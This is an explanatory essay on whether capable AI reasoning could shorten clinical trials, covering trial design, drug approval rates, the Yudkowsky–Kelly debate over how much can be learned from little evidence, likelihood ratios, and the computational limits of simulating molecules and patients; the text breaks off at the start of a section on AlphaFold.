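# Can Intelligence Replace Long Clinical Trials? What Reasoning Can and Cannot Tell Us About Drugs

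## What does a clinical trial show, and how long does it take?

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give a treatment to people and record what happens to them. Drug companies run trials to find out whether a new medicine works and what harm it does, and regulators use the results to decide whether the company may sell it. In the United States, the modern rules date from 1962, when Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. These require companies to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, and to get explicit approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they market it.

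Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), a notice from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) brings together 32 published studies of drug failure, starting with the year after the 1962 law. About 91% of the drugs that entered human testing in the 2010s never won approval, compared with about 90% in the 1960s.

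### How a controlled trial works

In 2026 Revolution Medicines, a biotechnology company, reported a trial of daraxonrasib, a pill for patients whose pancreatic cancer had spread and who had already had other treatment. Median survival, the time by which half the patients in a group had died, was 6.7 months in the comparison group and 13.2 months in the group taking the pill, as the drug researcher liangchang reports in *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*. The hazard ratio was 0.40, meaning that at any given time patients on the pill were dying at about 40% of the rate of the others.

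No single patient could have shown this. If someone takes the pill and lives for fourteen months, nobody can say how long that person would have lived without it. Researchers therefore compare groups and have to make sure the drug is the only important difference between them.

As the research charity BrightFocus explains in *Phases of Clinical Trials*, researchers start with a control group of patients who get either the current standard treatment or a placebo (an inactive lookalike) instead of the new drug. If Revolution Medicines had given its pill to every patient and compared them with patients in hospital records from five years earlier, it could have mistaken other changes over those years for an effect of the drug. Care improves over time. Scans also find tumours sooner, and earlier diagnosis makes patients seem to live longer after diagnosis even if no treatment does any good. Following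 a control group over the same months, in the same hospitals, guards against this mistake.

Randomisation means that chance decides which group each patient joins. If doctors chose, they might offer an unproven pill to their fitter patients, who would have lived longer anyway, or to the sickest, who have least to lose. Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences, such as age or tumour size, but not for differences nobody measured. Random assignment evens out both kinds on average, and does so more reliably as the groups grow.

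Blinding means that patients, and where possible their doctors and the people who assess them, do not know which treatment each patient is getting. It guards against bias from their expectations. Patients who believe they are on the new drug tend to report less pain, and doctors who believe it may look harder for improvement, so the result of an unblinded trial of a painkiller or an antidepressant is hard to trust. Blinding matters less when a trial measures survival, because recording a death takes no subjective judgment, although patients who learn that they are in the control group may still drop out or look for another treatment.

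A trial's endpoint is the outcome by which researchers judge it, such as survival. They choose the endpoint in advance because the same patients also yield tumour measurements, blood tests, weights and questionnaires, and a company that could choose among these afterwards would usually find a favourable result. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers check twenty unrelated outcomes, accepting for each the customary 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one outcome will look like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Some trials use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as cholesterol level, in place of the outcome that patients care about.

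A randomised controlled trial is an experiment in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets the comparison. Its result is an average for the kind of patient who took part. The daraxonrasib figures are strong evidence that the pill lengthens life in such a group, but a doctor cannot use them to predict which of the next ten patients will benefit.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

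A trial of that kind usually comes late in a drug's development. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 14 years from the first idea to launch, including 8 to 10 years between the first human dose and approval.

Before that first dose, a company tests its candidate in the laboratory and then in several animal species, looking for signs that it works and for toxic effects. It sends the animal data to the FDA with manufacturing details and a plan for the human studies, and the agency has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold. Filipova and colleagues cite one estimate that animal tests detect only 19% of serious human side effects. Several of them belong to organisations that promote or develop non-animal methods, so some caution about that number may be warranted, but few people in the field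 would defend animals as a substitute for patients. The FDA's public guide, *Step 3*, likewise says that preclinical research cannot replace studies in people.

Human testing then runs through three phases. The participant numbers and durations below are the FDA's typical figures. The pass rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), an analysis for the data company Citeline of 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023.

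| Stage | Participants | Typical length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| Regulatory review | No new participants | – | 91.8% |

In phase 1, researchers often give the drug to healthy volunteers, but they test cancer drugs in patients with the cancer being treated. They use animal data to help set doses, then adjust them to learn how much the body tolerates, what the immediate side effects are and how the drug behaves in the body. In phase 2, they give the drug to patients with the disease, look for early signs of benefit and choose a dose. These studies are too small to prove that the drug helps, so researchers seek that proof in phase 3 by comparing much larger groups. They also collect most of the safety data in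 phase 3.

The company then applies for approval. For decades the FDA generally expected two large controlled trials. In February 2026 two FDA leaders, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one trial would normally be enough if the company adds confirming evidence. That evidence may be a second trial, animal results, data on similar drugs or an account of how the drug acts in the body. The FDA therefore recognises mechanistic reasoning, which means predicting what a treatment will do from an account of how the body and the drug work, as support for a trial but not as a replacement for one.

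Phase 4 continues observation after the drug goes on sale. It covers more people over longer periods than the earlier trials. According to the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, this is how doctors notice harms that are uncommon or slow to develop. Phase 4 also includes patients whom the earlier trials' entry rules excluded.

The FDA's typical lengths for the three phases add up to less than seven years even at the top of each range, well short of IQVIA's ten. Some of the difference is time between trials, when companies study results, make decisions and prepare the next study. Finding patients is slow too. The average time to enrol a trial rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025, an IQVIA executive writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), while total development time fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9, then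 rose to 10. IQVIA sells services meant to shorten these delays, which is more reason to doubt its remedies than its dates. If the dates are right, a fair amount of the wait has little to do with how fast a disease or a drug acts.

Multiplying Chancellor's four pass rates gives an overall approval rate of 6.7%. Of 1,000 programmes that start phase 1, about 473 reach phase 2, 132 reach phase 3, 73 reach the regulator and 67 win approval. Earlier editions of the analysis gave overall rates of 10.4%, then 9.6%, then 7.9%. Part of the fall may reflect what companies work on, since cancer drugs, which have an approval rate of only 4.7%, make up a growing share of programmes.

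Other analysts get higher numbers, mostly because they count differently. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease, so a drug that fails in four diseases and succeeds in a fifth counts as four failures and one success. Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once, at its first approval. Across 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, they found 274 approvals for 2,092 drugs, or 13%. Their headline figure of 14.3% is the average of the companies' separate rates, which ranged from 8% to 23%. "Roughly one in ten" is a fair summary, and the rate does not seem to be changing much. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry were the same in 2025 as in 2024.

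### Efficacy, safety and the trouble in phase 2

Clinical trials test a drug's efficacy and safety, which require different evidence. Efficacy is whether patients do better on the drug than they would have done otherwise, and a single well-chosen endpoint can settle it. Safety is a more open-ended question because nobody can list in advance every harm a new molecule might do, and some harms are rare or take years to appear. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not occur at all among 3,000 participants. Approval therefore means that the known benefits outweigh the harms seen so far.

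Drugs also tend to fail on safety and on efficacy at different stages. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, a 2024 study, sorted 28,561 halted trials by the reason their sponsors gave. Sponsors were most likely to stop a trial for safety in phase 1, while stops for lack of effect were more common in phases 2 and 3. The most common reason overall, at 37%, was failure to enrol enough patients. Across all phases, sponsors stopped 2,197 trials for negative reasons, such as doubts about efficacy, and 977 for safety or side effects.

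Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is where researchers first test a claim about the disease in people. In phase 1 they mostly learn whether people tolerate the molecule and how long it stays in the blood. Chemists know a good deal about making molecules that behave well, and animal tests give some warning when they do not. For daraxonrasib, the claim tested in phase 2 was that RAS, a protein whose gene is mutated in roughly 90% of pancreatic tumours, keeps those cancers growing, so that blocking it would help the patient. A drug can hit its target perfectly and still do nothing for patients if the target does not drive the disease, or if the disease can progress without it. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* makes the same distinction, treating efficacy as a property of the hypothesis about the target and not of the molecule. Researchers will have tested that hypothesis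 in cells and mice, but a mouse with an artificial version of a disease differs from a person who has had the real one for ten years.

Of every 1,000 programmes, about 527 now end in phase 1 and 341 in phase 2. More end in phase 1 partly because every programme has to pass through it, but the pattern is also recent. Chancellor found that the phase 1 pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, which he attributes to companies enrolling patients earlier and looking for signs of efficacy straight away. If he is right, some of the efficacy testing once done in phase 2 now happens in phase 1. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes such as weak effect or toxicity, and the rest to commercial, strategic and other reasons.

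A good phase 2 result still leaves plenty of doubt, since the pass rate in phase 3 is 55%. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure*, a position paper by heart specialists, lists the usual causes of that doubt: few patients, surrogate endpoints and short follow-up.

### The dispute

Some people expect very capable AI to make much of this testing unnecessary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take a single year once AI designs better drugs. At current rates, about fifteen programmes enter phase 1 for each one that wins approval, so a reasoner that could pick the winner beforehand would make the other fourteen unnecessary, and the remaining trial might become close to a formality. The biologist Ruxandra Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that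 Amodei conflates the chance that a trial succeeds with the speed at which it produces data. Her example is osteoporosis, where a rat model predicts the response to drugs so well that 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, against about 58% across all diseases. Those trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough bones to break. On the choice of drug targets, liangchang is even more sceptical, arguing that most of the facts that would point to new kinds of drug are not yet in any data and have to be collected from living people. Much of the disagreement is about how far the obstacle is unused evidence, meaning facts already on record whose joint meaning nobody has noticed, and how far it is missing evidence, meaning facts that nobody has yet measured. A better reasoner could do a great deal with unused evidence, but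 if the missing fact is how many patients will be alive in three years, researchers still have to follow them for three years.

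## How much can be learned by reasoning from little evidence?

Mathematicians can settle a question without observing anything. They start from axioms, statements they agree to accept, and derive everything else by fixed rules. AI systems have become very good at this. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The theorem implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method is likely to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Seven weeks later the company released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts counts it as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI released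 the first proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, and the Hirsch disproof has also passed Lean's check.

A wrong guess wastes little time if it can be checked quickly. If a program can reject a faulty proof in minutes, an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, and nobody has to trust the system that found it. A drug company with a thousand promising molecules has no such quick test, and may need years and several thousand patients to find out that one of them does nothing. In *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, a physician who writes as chaotropy suggests that AI mastered mathematics and programming first because both have written rules that anyone can use to test an answer.

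A proof also does not show that its axioms describe the world. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning in *LLMs can't jump*. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction builds a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions about gravity, but could not have come up with the assumptions. People in this debate argue most about how Einstein came up with them and how much evidence he needed.

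### What Einstein had to go on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that scientists could learn much more from the evidence they already have. His example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 with almost no experimental data pointing towards it.

Einstein's earlier theory of special relativity built on the idea that someone in a closed room cannot tell how fast the room is moving. He tried to extend this idea to acceleration. He also knew that an object's resistance to being pushed always matches the strength with which gravity pulls on it. This looks like a coincidence in Newton's physics, but it would be necessary if gravity were itself a kind of inertia. The Earth would then be following the straightest possible path through a curved spacetime. The new theory also had to conserve energy and momentum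 and agree with special relativity. Einstein spent several years learning the mathematics, then wrote down the simplest theory with all these properties. It correctly gave the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's laws had not fully explained.

Yudkowsky thinks Einstein used a great deal of evidence, but indirectly. In his view, the laws physicists already knew resemble one another, and Einstein had learned enough from them about what a law looks like to rule out nearly every candidate for the next one. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists patch Newton's equations with separate, unexplained corrections for Mercury's orbit, clocks in aeroplanes and starlight that bends near the Sun. They find the simple theory only after decades of this, and insist that nobody could have found it sooner.

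Aaronson replied in the comments that the real history was less tidy. Between 1913 and 1915, the mistaken "hole argument" led Einstein to abandon general covariance, the requirement that the laws of physics take the same form in every system of coordinates. Aaronson wrote that one of the main reasons Einstein came back to it was that his equations gave a figure for Mercury that was too small by a factor of two.

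The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, further each century than Newton's theory predicts. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes a surviving manuscript from 1913 in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, calculated that Einstein's draft theory accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. In November 1915 Einstein repeated the calculation with his new equations and got all 43, using a method that *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) describes as virtually identical to the earlier one.

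Yudkowsky accepted the correction, which changes the lesson. Reasoning took Einstein from an enormous range of possible theories to a very small one, which is still remarkable. But he then spent two years on a wrong theory within that small range, and an old astronomical measurement helped him correct it. He was fortunate that astronomers had already made the observations, so he needed only some arithmetic to check a theory of gravity against Mercury's orbit.

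Selection is also a problem, as Yudkowsky himself acknowledges, because history books record the people who reasoned from little evidence and turned out to be right. One reader of his essay asked what percentage of scientists who tried Einstein's method had succeeded, and suggested Marx and Freud as two who had not. Nobody has that figure, and without it Einstein's success is poor evidence that the method is reliable. Yudkowsky advises collecting every scrap of evidence unless experiments are very costly or dangerous, as they are in much of medicine.

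Researchers have begun to test whether machines can repeat Einstein's feat. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it finds general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports on the first attempts at such "historical" models. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900 and described to it several physical effects that people could already observe at the time. Asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of the photon. Most of its answers failed and only imitated the language of old physics books. Another team set the limit at 1930 and found that its model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.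 Some old documents carry the wrong date, which can let later knowledge into the training text, so even a success would have been hard to interpret.

In a cleaner test, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws. The model learned something, but it arrived at a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. These results are evidence about how some current models learn, but fairly weak evidence about what a much better reasoner could do. Mullainathan himself described an AI's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős as real conceptual progress.

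### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky takes the argument much further in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral, set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Scientists read the pattern as binary digits and notice that it nearly repeats every 32 digits and again after 16,384, as if it described a grid of cells. After about four million digits, or a month and a half, the flickering stops, and the scientists have ten years to think before the next grid arrives.

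From the first grid, some people in the story guess that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The second grid is consistent with small movements of those objects, and the third shows how the movements change, which forces the physicists to revise their laws of motion. From the fifth onwards, each grid looks almost exactly as they expect. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and test whether the students' theories predict the other 224. The people in the story stand for an AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens who sent the message stand for the humans who built it.

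The argument behind the story starts with the basic laws of physics, which are short when written as equations. Mathematicians can invent the necessary tools before anyone has a use for them, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later needed. A reasoner with enough computing power could therefore list possible laws in advance, give the simpler ones a higher starting probability, and then adjust each probability according to how well the law fits the data. The ideal form of this procedure is Solomonoff induction, which covers every hypothesis that a computer could run. It would take infinite computing power, so it is an upper limit on this kind of reasoning and can't be used in practice.

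In principle, a reasoner can learn a great deal from little evidence. One binary digit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but twenty perfectly informative digits would pick out one hypothesis from a million. An ordinary video frame contains millions of digits. Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. The third frame matters because two positions of the apple give a speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing.

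The computational physicist titotal accepts in *could a superintelligence deduce* that the first few frames would be hugely informative, and that a reasoner might work out from them that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. Later frames quickly add less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The number of digits is a poor guide to the amount of information when most of them repeat what the reasoner already has.

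The frames show no sign that masses attract each other, titotal argues. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. They do attract each other, with a force of about two trillionths of a newton at half a metre, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance, use a ball of 160 kilograms and enclose the apparatus to keep out the wind. Many other theories fit the video equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. The apple might not be real, since titotal's own illustrations of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics projects with no law of gravity in the code.

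The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the reasoner would have general relativity under consideration, while titotal attacks the stronger claim that it could deduce the theory. The weaker claim may well be true, but it matters much less, because a reasoner that has thought of the right theory along with many wrong ones cannot yet use it to build anything. Defenders also point out that a real video contains more clues than titotal allows, from the background, the shadows and the camera's optics. These clues help somewhat, but the reasoner then also has to explain the camera, the planet and the apple tree, all of which take far longer to describe than the law of gravity.

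That last point matters most for medicine. The thought experiment works as well as it does because the law to be inferred is short and the world it describes has little noise. A human body obeys the same short laws, but predicting its behavior from them is much harder. Much of what a doctor wants to know also depends on accidents of evolution and of the patient's life, which those laws don't specify.

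A machine as simple as a double pendulum can show how much of a failure to predict comes from poor reasoning and how much from poor measurement. It consists of one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and its motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon become large ones. Researchers at IBM filmed a real one, and chaotropy fitted the standard equations of motion to the recordings. Given a measured starting position and speed, the equations tracked the real pendulum for a median of 0.91 seconds before the error passed a tenth of the arm's length. chaotropy then ran the equations from two starting points too close together for the camera to distinguish, and the two runs stayed together for 1.40 seconds. If the camera's errors are random from frame to frame, perfect reasoning from this film could extend the prediction by at most about half a second. A camera ten times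 as sharp might add another second.

### Kelly's objection

In September 2008, four months after Yudkowsky's essays, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. He was answering people who expected a superhuman AI to cure ageing and disease within days or years of its arrival. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone solves problems.

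Kelly's main example is ageing. He doubts that anyone, however clever, could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature does not contain enough facts. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take what he calls calendar time, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Kelly expects computer simulations to help, and to run much faster than real cells, but researchers would still have to test each simulation against real cells at the cells' own pace. He also argues that cleverer physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider. He thinks a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps a lot, and ask questions no human would, but he rejects the idea that discoveries would arrive all at once. Amodei, who is far more optimistic about medicine, also counts slow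 experiments and missing data among the limits on what intelligence can achieve.

One reply, *Think Twice* (2013), splits the disagreement into two questions: how much data a reasoner needs to reach a conclusion, and whether anyone can speed up experiments. On data, it lists inventions that people could have made much earlier. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record flew in 1783. Greek craftsmen built a bronze calculator of about 30 gears around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex for another 1,400 years. These are good examples of facts and materials going unused, and Kelly's essay offers no real answer to them. But an inventor could test a balloon the same afternoon, so the examples are weak evidence about questions that take a long time to test.

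The reply also cites an experiment in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 binary digits. The participants already knew his face, so they only had to pick him out from the people they could think of. Somebody who had never seen a portrait of Napoleon could not have learned his features from the picture. The experiment shows that a reasoner who already knows a lot can infer a lot from little evidence, which is also Yudkowsky's point about Einstein.

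*Think Twice* proposes speeding up experimental work by running each experiment faster, getting more out of each one, running many at once, and choosing better ones. Laboratories already do some of this. The essay describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests that a better scientist might learn from ten experiments what a worse one learns from a thousand, and that artificial chemical networks might imitate a cell's processes at higher speed.

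Kelly's claim that progress would be slow looks too strong after this, at least for anything researchers can study in a dish. His point about calendar time still holds for effects that take time to appear. Running 1,536 month-long experiments in parallel produces more results per month, but each experiment still covers only a month. If a drug causes harm in the fourth year, observing a million patients for one month will not reveal it unless researchers measure an early sign of it. *Think Twice* concedes that real experiments would still have to verify the models.

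### When two accounts predict the same thing

The limit that Kelly describes informally has an exact form. Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change a belief in the light of evidence. For two hypotheses, A and B, and some evidence E, it says:

odds of A over B after E = odds before E × P(E if A is true) / P(E if B is true)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is ten times as probable under A as under B, the odds of A over B increase tenfold. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

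Imagine a drug that patients start after cancer surgery. On account A, it kills the few tumour cells that the surgeon missed. On account B, it only stops them from dividing, and over several years some become resistant and grow again. Suppose both accounts predict a clear scan after one month in 99% of patients and differ only later, with 20% of patients relapsing within five years under A and 30% under B.

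Researchers now scan 200 patients after one month, and 198 of the scans are clear. That result is equally probable under both accounts, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An optimist who began with odds of 3 to 1 for A and a pessimist who began with odds of 1 to 3 both keep their original odds. Neither scanning 20,000 patients nor reasoning about the scans for any length of time would change either person's odds.

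Five years later, 44 of the 200 patients have relapsed. The likelihood ratio is now (0.20/0.30)⁴⁴ × (0.80/0.70)¹⁵⁶, which is about 20. The optimist's odds rise to about 60 to 1, or 98% confidence in A, and the pessimist's to almost 7 to 1, or 87%. They now largely agree, although the scans alone might never have settled their disagreement.

Yudkowsky accepts this limit, writing in *That Alien Message* that a binary digit, or bit, carries no information about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation. He thinks people put the limit much too low, since an ideal reasoner can learn something from even a tiny correlation. A yes-or-no observation can supply at most one bit of information. In the example trial, one patient's five-year result supplies only about a hundredth of a bit to someone who starts out undecided between A and B, because patients relapse under both accounts.

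Two hypotheses about a real drug, A and B, will seldom fit all the existing evidence equally well. That evidence includes animal studies, the drug's chemistry and the history of similar drugs, and some of it may be slightly more probable under A than under B. Bayes' rule also assumes that the reasoner has already worked out what each hypothesis predicts. Real scientists often have not, so reasoning can add a great deal here. In 1915 the anomaly in Mercury's orbit had been known for decades, and Einstein calculated that his new theory predicted it. His calculation used no new data, but it showed that the likelihood ratio, which everyone would have put near 1, was very far from 1.

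### Missing evidence and unused evidence

A better reasoner has a large advantage when evidence exists but hasn't been used, as with Mercury's orbit before Einstein did his calculation in 1915. But until somebody has taken the imaginary cancer drug for five years, there is no evidence of whether it prevents relapses in the fifth year, and a better reasoner can only make a better guess.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether the evidence needed to choose between two accounts already exists. Suppose that tumour cells release DNA into the blood as they die, so that account A predicts a brief rise in tumour DNA during the first week of treatment and account B does not. If a laboratory measured the patients' blood DNA that week for an unrelated reason and filed the results, the evidence already exists, and someone who thought to look could find it in an afternoon. Researchers who search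 published papers for unnoticed connections are hoping for cases like this. If the hospital froze the blood but nobody tested it, the evidence is missing but easy to get. If nobody took blood in the first week, no later reasoning can recover the evidence for those patients.

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Kelly therefore depends largely on how often the slow outcomes that doctors care about leave early traces that somebody has recorded. The answer probably varies by disease, and neither of them tries to find it. Yudkowsky takes his examples from physics, where a few laws govern everything and the same regularity turns up in many places. Kelly takes his from biology, but he simply asserts that the data are insufficient.

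Under the likelihood-ratio argument, a capable reasoner can save time in two ways. The first is to start from better priors, meaning more accurate odds before the new evidence comes in. If 30 of 40 earlier drugs of the same type had killed tumour cells outright, odds of 3 to 1 for account A would be reasonable on the day the company first made the molecule. Such odds are very useful for deciding which of twenty drugs to test first, but the drugs still need testing, because one in four with these odds would not kill tumour cells outright.

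The other is to choose a better experiment, and the gain can be large. Suppose the early rise in tumour DNA would appear in 80% of patients if A is true and 10% if B is true. One patient with the rise gives a likelihood ratio of 8, and two give 64, which is more than the researchers got from following 200 patients for five years. This gain comes from thinking about what to measure instead of the month-one scans, and no amount of further thought about the scans could have produced it. However, the blood test separates only the accounts that somebody has thought of. A third account, in which the drug kills the tumour cells but also slowly damages the heart, predicts the same rise in the first week and deaths in the fourth year.

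## Why can a drug's effects not be calculated from physics?

In principle, a simulation could remove the need to think of such accounts one at a time. If a computer could follow every atom in the drug and the heart for four years, the heart damage would appear whether or not anyone had suspected it. Physicists already have the laws such a simulation would need. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to equations too complicated to solve.

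Three separate obstacles prevent anyone from calculating a drug's effects from physics. The calculation requires too much computation, nobody knows exactly what is inside a particular patient on the day treatment starts, and small errors can grow until the answer is useless. A faster computer helps only with the first, a distinction people often miss when they say that biology is complicated.

### Electrons and binding

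Quantum mechanics describes the electrons in a molecule with a wave function, which gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. An aspirin molecule has 94 electrons, each with three coordinates. Even with a crude grid of ten positions per coordinate, a table of the wave function would have 10²⁸² entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular method, density functional theory, tracks only the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes three coordinates instead of 282. A computer can run this calculation for a drug-sized molecule in minutes or hours, and the resulting shapes and energies are usually accurate enough to be useful. Nobody knows the exact formula that links density to energy, so chemists test each version of the method against measured values.

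A drug usually acts by binding to a protein. The strength of binding depends on a difference in free energy, ΔG, between the bound and separate states:

ΔG = RT × ln(K)

Here R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and K is the drug concentration at which half the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. At body temperature, a change of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes binding strength tenfold. The binding energy of a good drug is only about 13 kilocalories per mole, a small difference between much larger energies of attraction among the protein, the drug and the surrounding water. The best current methods are typically wrong by about 1 kilocalorie per mole when they compare similar molecules, which is a factor of five in binding strength. That is accurate enough to help a chemist choose which of fifty variants to make first, but the chemist still has to make them and measure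 how well they bind.

### One second of one protein

To see a protein move, researchers use molecular dynamics. The program calculates the force on every atom, uses Newton's laws to move each atom a tiny distance, and then repeats the calculation from the new positions. Chemical bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so each step has to be shorter than that. The usual step is 2 femtoseconds. One second of motion therefore takes:

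1 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹⁴ steps

A small protein with the water around it has perhaps 50,000 atoms, and each step of the simulation takes something like a billion arithmetic operations. Simulating one second of motion would take about 5 × 10²³ operations, fewer than companies now use to train a single large language model. But the steps are serial, meaning that each one needs the result of the one before it. A thousand computers cannot each simulate a thousandth of the second at the same time, because all but the first would need starting positions for the atoms that have not yet been calculated. A single graphics processor simulates about a microsecond of motion a day, so it would need around 2,700 years. The Anton supercomputers, which D. E. Shaw Research builds only for this kind of simulation, are roughly a hundred times faster and would need a few decades.

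Many drugs stay attached to their protein for minutes or hours, but researchers can calculate how strongly a drug binds without simulating all of that time. Binding strength depends on the free-energy difference between the bound and separate states, which is the same whatever the route between them. Because researchers know in advance that this is the quantity they want, they can calculate it from many short simulations run in parallel.

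A brute-force simulation of a patient has no such shortcut. A human body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and simulating a year takes 1.6 × 10²² steps. With the same number of operations per atom per step, that requires about 2 × 10⁵⁴ operations, roughly 10²⁷ times the arithmetic in the largest AI training runs. Ordinary molecular dynamics also doesn't let chemical bonds break or form, so even this simulation would leave out most of the body's chemistry.

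### Small errors

In a chaotic system such as chaotropy's double pendulum, a small error at the start grows exponentially:

error after time t = starting error × e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast it grows. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size anyone can accept, which happens at time:

T = (1/λ) × ln(largest acceptable error / starting error)

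The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the starting measurement's precision, so making that measurement ten times as precise adds only 2.3/λ, however precise it already was. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments ten times as precise would add about six and a half days, and instruments a million times as precise would add about forty. The real gain is smaller, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

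The motion of atoms in water is far harder to predict. Errors in their simulated positions grow by a factor of about e every picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), so two simulations that initially differ only in the sixteenth decimal place will have the molecules in completely different positions after about 40 picoseconds. This matters little for calculating binding strength, which is an average over a huge number of possible paths, and the average is stable even though no single path is. Similarly, a meteorologist can predict that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on July 20.

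A trial result is also an average, so chaos alone does not prevent anyone from calculating it. This makes the butterfly effect a weaker argument against simulated medicine than it first appears.

The body also corrects many errors. If two otherwise identical people eat different lunches, their blood sugar will differ at one o'clock but be nearly the same by evening. For blood sugar, body temperature and the acidity of the blood, λ is in effect negative in a healthy person, so a model that starts from a slightly wrong value ends up close to the right one. Other processes amplify small events. One mutated cell that keeps dividing becomes a billion cells, or about a cubic centimetre of tumour, after 30 doublings. A small tear in the lining of an artery can cause a fatal clot within an hour. Specialists have not agreed on whether the normal heartbeat is chaotic in the strict sense, and the journal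 *Chaos* published a set of papers on the question in 2009.

The body seems to be stable in most respects most of the time, but many of the events that trials count are exceptions. Physics is unlikely ever to predict the date of one person's heart attack years ahead. Predicting the number of heart attacks among 10,000 similar people is much more reasonable, provided we know what to put into the calculation.

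### Why AlphaFold succeeded

Protein folding is the usual counterexample to this pessimism. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what can bind to it. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Finding the actual shape by experiment could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021 DeepMind released structures for nearly every human protein, predicted by its AI system AlphaFold.

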